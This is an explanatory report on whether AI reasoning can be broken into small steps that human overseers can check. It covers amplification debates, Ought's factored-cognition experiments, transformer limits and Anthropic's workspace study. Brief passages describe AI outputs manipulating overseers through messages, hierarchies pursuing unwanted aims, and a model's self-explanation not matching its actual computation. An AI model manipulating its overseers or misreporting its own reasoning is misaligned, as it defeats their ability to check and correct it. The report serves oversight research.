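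Machines also need regularities in a table, because a computer performing a billion billion operations a second would take about four hundred years to work through a typical one with a hundred factors.

Quinlan's decision tree for chess endgames shows how much regularity can reduce the number of steps. The tree used 49 features of a position and contained 84 tests. If each feature were a yes or a no, a typical table over 49 features would need more than eleven trillion operations.

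Many functions need a longer recipe than parity but a far shorter one than the arbitrary table. A recipe with ten million operations is extremely short by Shannon's standard for forty factors. A computer could finish it in a fraction of a second, but a person taking ten seconds per operation would need more than three years. An AI could learn many useful functions of this kind. There is no theorem for how common they are in medicine or engineering, because that depends on how the world works and on which questions people want answered. To find out, researchers would have to take judgements that AI systems actually make and look for the shortest recipe that gives the same answers on new cases.

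The mathematics also doesn't provide a way to find the recipe. The child's tally is obvious to anyone who knows the rule about odd numbers, but someone who had only a list of switch positions and whether the lamp was on for each might study it for a long time before thinking of the rule.

### Carrying out the steps and understanding the whole

The child on the stairs knows why her method works. She can always tell from the word she is saying whether she has passed an odd number of raised switches, and this one fact explains every step. Ms Lodge's intermediate results make sense too, since a person might want a "good urban house".

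The intermediate results in a recipe for an arbitrary table generally have no such meaning. The thirty-thousandth operation might combine the results of the 212th and the 18,450th. Someone who carried out the whole recipe would be like the clerk who works through a neural network's arithmetic. Exchanging width for length therefore always produces steps that a person can carry out, but the person may not be able to follow the reasoning.

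The more operations a calculation takes, the more mistakes a person is likely to make. A clerk who gets 99.99 per cent of operations right would make about five errors in 52,000, and any of them might reverse the answer. She could catch most of them by repeating the work or sharing it with colleagues, but that would take more effort.

### Dividing thought among people who each see a little

AI safety researchers have debated a more practical version of this problem. If people could answer very hard questions by dividing them among many helpers, each handling a small part, an AI trained to imitate the helpers might be capable and safe. Paul Christiano, one of these researchers, based a proposal he calls amplification on this idea. In *Universality and security amplification*, he hopes many agents working together could handle a complicated question by dividing it into simpler ones.

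*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the proposal, summarises the procedure. A person H starts with a simple AI assistant, A₀. In the amplification step, H answers questions with the help of many copies of A₀. In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant, A₁, to do what H and the copies did together, but faster. Then H works with many copies of A₁, and so on:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

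If every helper may pass on two smaller questions, then after a hundred rounds the assistant is in theory imitating a hierarchy of 2¹⁰⁰ helpers, more than all the people who have ever lived. That hierarchy could work through a typical table with a hundred factors. But the distilled assistant is much smaller, so it could learn to imitate the hierarchy only if the answers had regularities. Amplification is a bet that valuable thinking can be divided and that the result can be compressed.

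William Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that how much each helper sees makes a large difference. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day for each question and may read as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a limited set. The limit is for security, since a message might contain a threat or a misleading argument that turned its reader against the project, and the reader could then pass it on to other helpers. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ would probably not. Saunders calculates that, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the smaller set allows messages of two words and the larger set allows messages of seven.

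Saunders points out that someone could write down a low-bandwidth overseer's response to every possible message, and then use the list in place of the person. Anyone who doubts that a huge organisation of such lists could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. Shannon's two-input operations are also lists, with only four entries each, and enough of them can compute any function, so the organisation could do the task in principle. It is uncertain how large the organisation would have to be, and who would work out how to divide the task.

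Saunders worries that breaking a task into small steps loses knowledge that people use when they see the whole task but can't put into words or divide into parts. Christiano accepts that a translator who saw only a few words of a sentence at a time would do worse than one who read all of it. In Saunders's description, people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would then learn from that explicit reasoning instead of learning to think as people do.

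Christiano used a game based on the idea of debate between AIs to suggest that even recognition can be broken into small steps. Two players argue about what is in a picture before a judge who can't see it. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. When challenged, the player says that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily. If he is right, people can support a judgement that draws on thousands of pixels at once by making claims that a judge can consider one at a time. But three informal rounds are weak evidence, and the reasons a player gives may not be what made the player see a cat.

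### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that breaking the thought into parts would preserve what mattered about the thinkers. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* contains his March 2018 objections and Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, although the man doesn't. Searle meant to show that following a program isn't understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole might well understand Chinese. He instead draws the lesson that the man can't use the room to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what the characters mean. Similarly, a great many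 well-meaning helpers could each follow instructions correctly while the organisation they formed pursued something none of them would want. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

He illustrated the difficulty by imagining clever helpers who each work for one day, starting with only arithmetic and getting as far as algebra by the evening. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how quickly the slope of the error changes. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for an engineer to use. The helpers could succeed by acting as the parts of a computer running a more intelligent program. But then the program would be doing the thinking, and nobody in the organisation could tell whether it was using the method for good or ill.

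Christiano agreed that a system made of well-behaved parts need not behave well, but he was making a different argument. He said systems go wrong because something in them is optimising for the wrong result, so he wanted to start with weak assistants that don't do this and combine them in ways that don't introduce it. He thought that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. As for Hessian-free optimization, he proposed to "actually run the experiment", with tasks within reach of current systems. He called the dispute "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped they could find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

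The mathematics guarantees that the helpers could reach any answer a computer could, but this supports Christiano less than it might seem to, because in the worst case they would do so as Yudkowsky feared, by carrying out operations that mean nothing to them. Yudkowsky's example may also be unfair, because it depends so heavily on the helpers having only one day. Human mathematicians have years to learn calculus, and they inherit books that make it easier. Helpers who could write such books for one another would do better, but somebody would still need enough time to read them.

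Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against dividing the oversight of plans than against dividing the checking of proofs. If every step of a proof is valid and the axioms are true, the conclusion is true, so nobody has to see the whole. Lean's kernel relies on this. But thirty people could each approve a harmless part of a plan that was harmful as a whole. One part might be buying a chemical, and another might be renting the room where somebody else would mix it.

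### What Ought found

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, spent several years testing whether people can divide thinking in this way, an idea it called factored cognition. It helped with an early trial in the autumn of 2018, in which programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles. Each had ten minutes with the problem and earlier players' notes and code. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. In the longest chain, none of the 41 players had time to find a mistake in one line of code.

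The organisers didn't consider this a fair comparison with working alone. The players were inexperienced, and many puzzles attracted only a few people. Some supporters of amplification had expected poor results, because explaining a half-finished solution can take longer than ten minutes. They also argue that copies of one AI would have an advantage over strangers, because developers could design a good system of notes once and every copy would use it in the same way.

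By October 2019 Ought had stopped asking people to divide up the work of producing an answer and was asking them to divide up the work of evaluating what an expert had produced. More than sixty participants were spending over 150 hours a week on its experiments. Ought (2020) described in detail one experiment that used reviews by the American film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim was either very probably true or very probably false, and in both cases the expert built an argument for it out of smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert then added quotations to undermine the argument.

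Without seeing the review, each judge read one step of the argument, such as a smaller claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. At least four judges assessed each step. Ought accepted an argument only if its weakest step passed, and analysed 2,722 judgements this way. The table shows the results with the pass mark that worked best for each form of argument.

| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
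|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

So a group of people who each saw only a fragment did somewhat better than chance. But Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, which makes the results look better than they should. With two other reasonable settings, accuracy on the longest arguments fell to 59 and 55 per cent. Ought also couldn't tell whether adding the smaller claims made a real difference. Judges disagreed widely about the same step.

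Under one setting the method accepted nine false claims, and Ought thought that steps that were still too complex had contributed to eight of them. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political message spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. Each smaller claim looked relevant, and the judges didn't notice that none of them connected the excitement to the politics. Oberauer's students made a similar mistake when they remembered the words but lost track of which went where.

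Some true claims failed because the evidence for them was spread too thinly across the review. A reviewer might make it clear over two paragraphs that a film is avant-garde, or good, without stating it in any one sentence. A judge who sees only a few short quotations misses a point that is easy to get from the whole passage. Ought expected longer arguments to help, but the arguments in this experiment averaged only about four steps, too few to show much about what a large hierarchy could do. The experiment also didn't involve anything too large for a person to take in at once, since anybody could have read the review.

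Ought then built Elicit, an AI research assistant. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on a forum, it described Elicit's design as "an implementation of factored cognition", which supervises how the system reasons rather than what it concludes. Ought (2023) announced in September that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now a separate company, and transferred most of its staff. A forum post, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, says that Ought became inactive because its attempts at factored cognition had failed. Ought itself said that a company could raise more money and expand the work. The post also fairly points out, in Christiano's defence, that Ought wanted sub-problems that people could finish quickly, which amplification doesn't require.

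### An experiment that could settle it

Ought hoped eventually to see accuracy rise as arguments got deeper, until people who knew nothing about a subject could reliably spot-check complex arguments by experts in it. Nobody in these experiments came close to that.

A more direct test would vary the number of interacting factors while keeping the amount of reading the same, as Halford did with his cake problems. The questions would need known answers and would have to come from real work in fields such as medicine or engineering, since invented tables would only confirm Shannon's arithmetic. Each helper would see a few lines. Copies of an AI model could replace the helpers, which would make very large hierarchies practical. If the number of small steps needed for a given accuracy grew roughly in line with the number of factors, people could expect to divide most of an AI's wide steps into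 a manageable number of small ones. If it about doubled with every added factor, however the helpers divided the work, human overseers would fall too far behind to catch up somewhere between twenty and forty factors.

That would measure the effort required, but Yudkowsky's objection needs a separate test. The experimenters could plant errors that are harmless within each part but serious when the parts are combined, like the missing link in the argument about the Chinese ban, and see whether anyone in the hierarchy noticed. If the helpers regularly gave right answers but missed these errors, they would be carrying out the reasoning without following it.

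In either test, success would be stronger evidence than failure. Dividing a real thirty-factor judgement well would prove that it can be done, while a failed attempt might only mean that nobody had yet thought of the right intermediate concepts. The case that some reasoning has to weigh many factors at once would become strong if capable AI systems searched hard for ways to break their own accurate judgements into a short series of small steps and repeatedly found none.

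## Whether today's AI systems consider more at once than people do

People will need to break up an AI's wide steps only if it takes them. The doctor's system, with its thirty interacting factors, is a made-up example, and until recently nobody could say much about how many things a real language model considers at once. Researchers now have proofs about what the design of these models allows, and methods for reading some of what happens inside them.

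### What a language model does in one step

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, usually dozens. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A reader sees only the resulting token, so this report counts a forward pass as a single reasoning step, meaning one that leaves no record of anything in between.

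The model keeps a vector at each position in the text. This vector is a list of thousands of numbers that represents what the model has computed there so far. Each layer updates these vectors in two stages. Attention moves information between positions, and then a small network processes the vector at each position separately.

Attention compares positions in pairs. From the vector at each position, the model computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at position *i* by the key at position *j*, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score, *qᵢ* · *kⱼ*. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

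weight of *j* for *i* = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*) / Σₘ exp(*qᵢ* · *kₘ*).

Finally, it averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the vector at *i*. In "The nurse rang the doctor because she had found a rash", most of the weight at "she" might go to "nurse", which would add information about the nurse to the vector at "she".

Later layers compare the results of earlier layers, so the final vector can depend on a combination of many tokens even though each comparison involved only two. A forward pass might combine thirty factors at once, or it might take a series of narrow steps that never appear in the output. The answer would be the same either way, so it is hard to tell which happened. Someone who could read the layers might be able to follow the narrow steps, but not a single step that combined many factors.

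### Access to text, blending and deliberate reasoning

AI companies often state how much text a model can accept. This limit is closer to a measure of how much information the model has available than of its working memory, which is how much it can relate at once. The doctor can spread a patient's whole record in front of her and still be unable to relate more than about four entries at a time.

Blending information is a different ability, because it doesn't require singling out any one piece. One attention calculation can average information from thousands of positions, and people also blend many features automatically when they recognise a face.

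Deliberate reasoning needs separate items that the reasoner can use in whatever way the task requires. For example, a person who holds "France" in mind can then think of its capital, its currency or its neighbours. A model's capacity for this kind of reasoning is the counterpart of human working memory, and the amount of text the model accepts is a very poor measure of that capacity.

The *n*-back task, which psychologists use to test working memory, shows how easily having many items available can be confused with considering them all at once. A person sees letters one after another and has to say whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. This gets harder as *n* grows, because the person must remember the last *n* letters in order and update them with each new letter. A language model still has every letter available, so it only needs to look up one position and compare two letters.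 A high score would show that the model can find things in a text, while a low score might mean only that it had miscounted the positions.

### Finding pairs and finding triples

Because attention compares positions in pairs, some tasks are much easier for it than others. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, proved this for two simple tasks. (Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models.)

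Take a list of hours on a clock, where 12 counts as zero. In the pair task, the network must say for each hour whether some hour in the list brings the total to 12. For 5, it needs a 7. Attention can do this very cheaply if the queries and keys place each hour on a circle. For numbers that wrap round at *M*, as hours do at 12, the score can be

*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* = *c* cos(2π(*xᵢ* + *xⱼ*)/*M*),

which is largest when the two numbers add up to a multiple of *M*. If *c* is large, nearly all the weight goes to a match, or to a blank token when there is no match. One attention unit whose vectors contain just three numbers can do this even for a long list.

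In the triple task, the network must say whether two hours in the list bring the total to 12, as 3 and 4 do for 5. It cannot score 3 correctly on its own, because 3 is useful only if the list also contains a 4. Sanford and colleagues show that a single attention layer can do this for every list of *N* numbers only if its number of attention units, multiplied by the length of their vectors and the number of bits in each entry, grows almost in proportion to *N*. To prove this, they imagine two people who each have part of the input and want to know whether two sets overlap. A smaller layer would let the two people find out by exchanging fewer bits than computer scientists know to be necessary.

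Engineers could instead score each position against every pair of positions. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* discusses this design, and the computation it requires is a major bottleneck, according to the 2026 survey. For a text of 1,000 tokens, ordinary attention computes a million scores, while this design would compute a billion.

The theorem applies only to a single layer, and Sanford and colleagues only conjecture that deeper networks have the same difficulty. Two layers can handle the restricted lists used in the proof. The task also becomes easy if the other two members of a triple are always next to each other, because one layer can add up neighbours and the next can look for a pair. Sanford and colleagues suspect that language rarely requires the hard version. A subject, verb and object, for example, usually appear close together.

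The theorem also doesn't limit how many items a model can relate once it has found them. If a position's vector specifies which *q* items to collect, one attention unit can collect them, provided its own vectors have somewhat more than *q* numbers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, used 128 numbers in each of these vectors. The second stage of the next layer can then process all the collected items jointly, and the proofs put no limit on what it computes. So the design of a transformer probably allows steps that relate thirty factors, but training may not produce them.

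### How much information a pass can carry

In most language models, each position in the text can draw only on earlier positions, so a model has to process the first half of a problem without knowing what the second half will be. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) used this constraint to measure a problem's difficulty in *Lost in Transmission*. They imagine cutting the input at any point and letting the later part use only a summary of the earlier part, with a fixed number of bits, and a fixed number of tokens looked up there. They call a problem easy if the same small limits are enough for inputs of any length, and hard if the limits have to grow.

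| Problem | What must cross the cut | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Find a given item in a list | One token | Easy |
| Does any number form a pair with the last one? | One token | Easy |
| Is the number of ones odd? | One bit | Easy |
| Are there more ones than zeros? | A running count, which needs more bits for longer lists | Hard |
| Do any two numbers form a triple with the last one? | Almost the whole list | Hard |
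| Does a path join two points in a network? | An amount that grows with the number of links | Hard |

The lamp with thirty switches is on the easy side, although all thirty switches interact. Only one bit has to cross the cut, like the one word that the child on the stairs remembers. (Transformers often have trouble learning this rule in a form that works for long inputs, so a problem that is easy in theory may not be easy in practice.)

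Schnabel and colleagues then tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without letting them write out any reasoning. Most did consistently well on the easy problems. Accuracy on the hard ones fell as the inputs grew, and with 200 items even the largest models did no better than guessing. The pattern was the same with more realistic material, where models were much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at deciding whether most of the reviews were positive.

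They also struggled to track variables in computer code. A short version of the task might give p = "a", q = "b", r = q, s = p, t = r and ask for the value of t, which is "b". A person doing this in her head has to remember which letter goes with which name, the kind of binding Oberauer's students lost.

The researchers conclude that models of any size can accurately pass only about the same small amount of information from one part of a text to another. They don't know why, but they speculate that the limit may help models generalise. This is similar to the argument that people think better because their memories are small.

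Models can work around the limit by reasoning in writing. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a model can solve anything a computer can solve even if each step receives only two bits of summary and three looked-up tokens, though it may need an impractical number of steps. OpenAI's o3, which could reason in writing for as long as it needed, did extremely well on the hard problems. It and a similar Google model sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens on a single problem.

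In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove that for the majority, triple and path problems, the number of tokens of written reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. The proof is about an idealised model, but real ones behaved similarly. GPT-5.2's written reasoning grew roughly in line with the input, Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens, and accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers limited the tokens too tightly. These models seem to handle large problems much as a person with paper does, by taking more steps, which is evidence against the idea that they take in a whole problem at once.

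### Anthropic's search for a workspace

None of this shows which concepts a model uses while it works. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a method for reading some of them. The paper draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that all of them can use. The researchers looked for a similar store in Claude, and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

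They began with concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it isn't about to. Suppose someone slightly changes the vector at one position in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. The researchers calculated Jacobians for 1,000 passages and averaged them:

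*J*(layer) = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer, *t*),

where *h* is the vector at a given layer and position, and *t*′ is any position from *t* onwards. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one passage. Multiplying a vector by this table, and then applying the model's usual method of turning its last vector into words, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The words at the top of the list show which concepts are present. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, and the part of the model's activity that it picks out the J-space.

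One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the concept of a spider to reach its answer.

They tested for five properties that people associate with conscious thought. The table gives an example of each.

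| Property | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report what is there | Asked it to think of a sport, then replaced "soccer" with "rugby" | It named rugby |
| It can change the contents on request | Asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting | "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space |
| It uses the contents to reason | Replaced the hidden middle step in two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
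| Many processes can use the same item | Replaced "France" with "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | All three answers changed to China's |
| Routine processing doesn't need it | Replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage | It called the language French, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish |

Replacements like the one with France and China worked less often than the examples suggest. Of 192, only 76 gave the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Replacing countries worked almost every time, but replacing relations between numbers never worked at normal strength. The researchers also checked that the J-space was responsible for the effect. They split the model's pattern for a concept into the part inside the J-space, which made up about 6 or 7 per cent of it, and the rest. In the experiment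 with sports and similar categories, replacing the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the rest.

Removing the workspace harmed some tasks much more than others. At each position, over a range of layers, the researchers deleted the ten most active J-space patterns, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still answered multiple-choice questions, judged the mood of a text and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But when they removed patterns over the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its workspace intact. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it could write out its working, because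 it could then put on the page what it would otherwise have had to hold in the workspace, as a person does when multiplying with a pencil.

### How many concepts the workspace holds

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the J-space holds "only a few dozen concepts at a time". That would be several times the human figure, but the detailed results support a much lower number.

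The high estimate comes from trying to rebuild the vector at one position out of word patterns. The researchers kept adding patterns until another one helped no more than a random pattern would, typically at about 25. But many of the words are related, so 25 active words may amount to a single thought. For example, after the model had read only the word "shark", the J-space contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

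Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and looked at the J-space after each word. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far, mostly recent ones, and that number stayed flat as the list went on. Even this total combines all the middle layers, and a single layer held only one or two words.

Lists from one category gave a very different result. After the model had read the first few animals, nearly all 80 animal words were present, including those it had yet to read. The model was representing the category, much as the shopper remembers "fruit" instead of oranges and bananas. When a list changed from animals to colours, most of the animal words disappeared after a single colour.

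In another experiment, the model copied a sentence while thinking about two other things. It could think about citrus fruits and farm animals together without much trouble. When one of the tasks was arithmetic, the two tasks rarely appeared at the same position, and the answer to the sum appeared in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the model had only the sum to think about. Some mental work apparently makes it harder for the model to think about other things at the same time, as it does for people.

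The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, commented on drafts of the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they noted that 25 concepts would exceed most estimates for people, but thought the method had probably inflated the number. They suggested that the contents might best be understood as a single "state of mind". The experiments with lists, which Anthropic added after the first draft of their commentary, support their view.

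On these figures, the model holds about as many unrelated things as a person, or perhaps fewer. But the comparison is rough and could underestimate the model. People in memory experiments are trying to memorise words, but the model had not been asked to. There was also little need for it to keep the words, since attention could retrieve them from the text. Each position in a text has its own workspace, and later positions can draw on all the earlier ones. A person who loses track of a word can't recover it from an earlier workspace in this way.

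The lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show what role the model has assigned to each. People seem to reach their limit on assigning roles before their limit on holding items, so the number of words in the J-space may be a poor guide to how many things the model can relate. A closer comparison would test models on Halford's cake problems, with written reasoning switched off, to see where their accuracy collapses.

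### The attempt to repeat the findings

Anthropic also published responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One was from Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of language models. He was convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, and he and two junior researchers had repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, which anyone can download.

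Their results were similar but weaker. Replacing a concept had a small effect on what Qwen reported, and asking it to think about something had moderate success in changing the J-space. The layers fell into bands, though less neatly than in Claude. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thought this might be because his team had made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable.

The result for two-step questions was ambiguous. Replacing the hidden middle step changed Qwen's answer, but replacing the answer directly always worked better. Nanda thought the questions might have been too easy to show whether Qwen reasoned in two steps. If the pattern for France resembles the one for Paris, replacing France also partly replaces Paris, which could change the answer even if Qwen never reasoned from one to the other. This objection is weaker for Claude, because replacing the middle step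 took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer did, as expected if Claude worked out the middle step first.

Nanda was less sure of the finer details of the workspace's structure, and he did not describe repeating the measurement of its capacity. The figure of six unrelated words therefore comes only from Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

### What models can solve in one pass

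Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49 without writing out any steps. The lens showed 21 reaching the top of the list about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only near the end.

The model combined the four numbers in three internal steps, each of which related two numbers and their result. A schoolchild could follow every step, but the model didn't write them down, so from outside they looked like a single step that combined all four numbers. The two-step questions about spiders and countries also involve a short chain of narrow, unwritten steps.

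Nanda says leading models can do arithmetic with two or three steps in a single pass, and expects larger models to manage more. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can do in one pass, because each step has to finish before the next can use its result. Companies have released stronger models since these experiments, and some may manage considerably more steps. That would make their reasoning harder to observe, but it wouldn't show that they consider more at once in any single step.

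In writing, a good word may have to meet several requirements at once. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight", and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned word with "light", the model wrote "morning light". It chose "coming" or "morning" to fit the planned rhyme as well as the grammar and sense of the line. These are only a few factors, and a reader can easily see why the word fits.

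### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model loses much of the information it has computed whenever it writes a token. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, while the vector behind it contains thousands of numbers. Some researchers have therefore trained models to feed the vector into the next pass instead of turning it into a token. Researchers at Meta did this in 2024 with a small model called Coconut, and suggested that a single vector could represent several possible next steps at once.

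A search for a route between towns shows how this might work. Suppose each town has its own direction in vector space, so that adding several towns' directions gives a single vector that represents them all. Town A has roads to B and C, so after one step the vector is B + C. If B leads to D, and C leads to E and F, the next vector is D + E + F. The search follows every branch at once, so the number of steps depends only on the route's length. A model reasoning in writing would have to explore one branch and then return for the others. In Tomlinson and colleagues' idealised model, the number of tokens needed for such a problem grows at least in proportion to the number of roads.

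A model can hold several lines of search at once without reasoning in wide steps. In this example, the towns in the vector don't affect one another. The same simple rule replaces each town with its neighbours, and a person with a map could follow them one by one. This search resembles Sotala's design with several streams of attention, in which each stream can reason narrowly. The step would be wide only if the model had to weigh the branches against one another at once.

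Ordinary models may not represent several alternatives for long. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude an artificial input halfway between the names of two countries, the early layers reflected the mixture. The model's internal vector was usually close to one country or the other from a little over a third of the way through the layers. The experiment tested one ambiguous word, not planning, but it suggests that a model might need special training to carry several possibilities forward.

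Vector-based reasoning seems to have remained largely experimental in 2026. GPT-5.2 and the other reasoning models in the studies above work through problems in tokens, and in July Nanda still described models that reason mainly in vectors as a future development. He warned that methods like the Jacobian lens might not work on such models, because heavy training could move their internal patterns away from anything that corresponds to words.

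### Wide blending and narrow deliberation

The best candidate for a wide step in Anthropic's experiments happened mostly outside the workspace. When Sonnet 4.5 read a protein's raw letter sequence, the protein's biological function appeared in the J-space. One letter gives almost no information about what a protein does, so the model must have combined many of them, unless it recognised the sequence from its training. The lens showed only the conclusion, and it misses most of the model's other processing too, because the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's vectors.

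Models can therefore combine far more written material at once than a person can, though often imprecisely. The models that Schnabel and colleagues tested could not reliably tell in one pass whether most of 200 symbols were ones, even though this requires only an equally weighted sum, about the simplest way to combine them. This failure fits fairly well with the "resource" theory of human working memory, which holds that people remember each item less precisely as more are added.

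There is much less evidence that models deliberately relate many factors in a single step. In these experiments, Claude kept only a few unrelated concepts active and worked through a sum one operation at a time, and reasoning models needed to write more as problems grew. No result here shows a model deliberately relating more than about four interacting factors at once. However, the experiments weren't designed to detect this, and the lens could easily miss it. The evidence suggests that models automatically blend more at once than people do, but it doesn't settle whether any current model can also deliberately consider more at once.

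If the doctor's system resembled these models, its answer might come from automatic blending, and the thirty entries it cited might be an explanation it put together afterwards. Dehaene and Naccache recall that Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. The doctor can't yet use the Jacobian lens to find out whether the system used something close to a weighted sum, which she could follow as a running total, or a blend that depended on how the entries modified one another.

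## Whether people can learn the methods that machines find

Even if the doctor can't inspect the system's reasoning, she might learn to make its judgements herself. Its thirty factors would then become a few chunks in her memory, and she could follow its answers much as one chess master follows another's game. This would work only if the system's method can be reduced to ideas that a person can hold in mind. People have tried to learn several methods that machines found, with results ranging from near-total failure to complete success. Most of these attempts involved games, where improvement is easy to measure.

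### Working backwards from the end of a game

Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A computer can solve this game by starting at the end. If no counters are left, the player to move has already lost. With one, two or three left, she takes them all and wins. With four left, every move hands her opponent a winning pile, so she loses. Carrying on in this way fills in a table:

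| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses |

Most people who study the table will soon notice that a player should always leave a multiple of four, even though the table contains no reasons. This rule replaces the whole table and also works for a pile of a million.

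Programmers solve chess endgames in the same way. Suppose White is winning, and let *D* be the number of moves White still needs to give checkmate. The program lists every arrangement of a few pieces and sets *D* to 0 wherever Black is already checkmated. It then works backwards:

*D*(White to move) = 1 + the smallest *D* that White can reach

If every Black move leads to a position already known to be won for White, then *D* for the position with Black to move is the largest *D* among the positions Black can reach.

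The program repeats this until it finds no more wins. Anyone with the finished database can play perfectly by looking up the position after each possible move and choosing the move that leads to the best number. But the database contains no reason for a move beyond the number. Building it doesn't show whether chess endgames have anything like the rule of four.

These databases are enormous. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement from a free chess website, describes tables that take up 63 tebibytes and cover only about 1.3 per cent of the legal positions with eight pieces.

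### Endgames that people learned and endgames that defeated them

Chess masters can normally win with a queen against a rook. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two international masters repeatedly failed to do so against a perfect defence played from a database built by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories. According to van Emden and Vellino, the masters then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but they could not get an explanation from the program or from Thompson.

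A year later Walter Browne, the US champion, took up the same challenge, which ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) mentions in a history of the subject. He too failed at first to win within the fifty moves allowed by the rules. After about two and a half weeks of study, he had learned enough to beat the database from another position, though not to play as well as it did. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, and he captured the rook on the fiftieth.

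John Roycroft, who edited a magazine about chess endgames, made a more systematic attempt. He was a strong player but not a master. He had already taught himself to win with a rook against a knight, and made no mistakes when researchers tested him against a database. For a harder test he chose two bishops against a knight. Chess players had generally thought this endgame was a draw until 1983, when Thompson's database of about 250 million positions showed that the bishops nearly always win.

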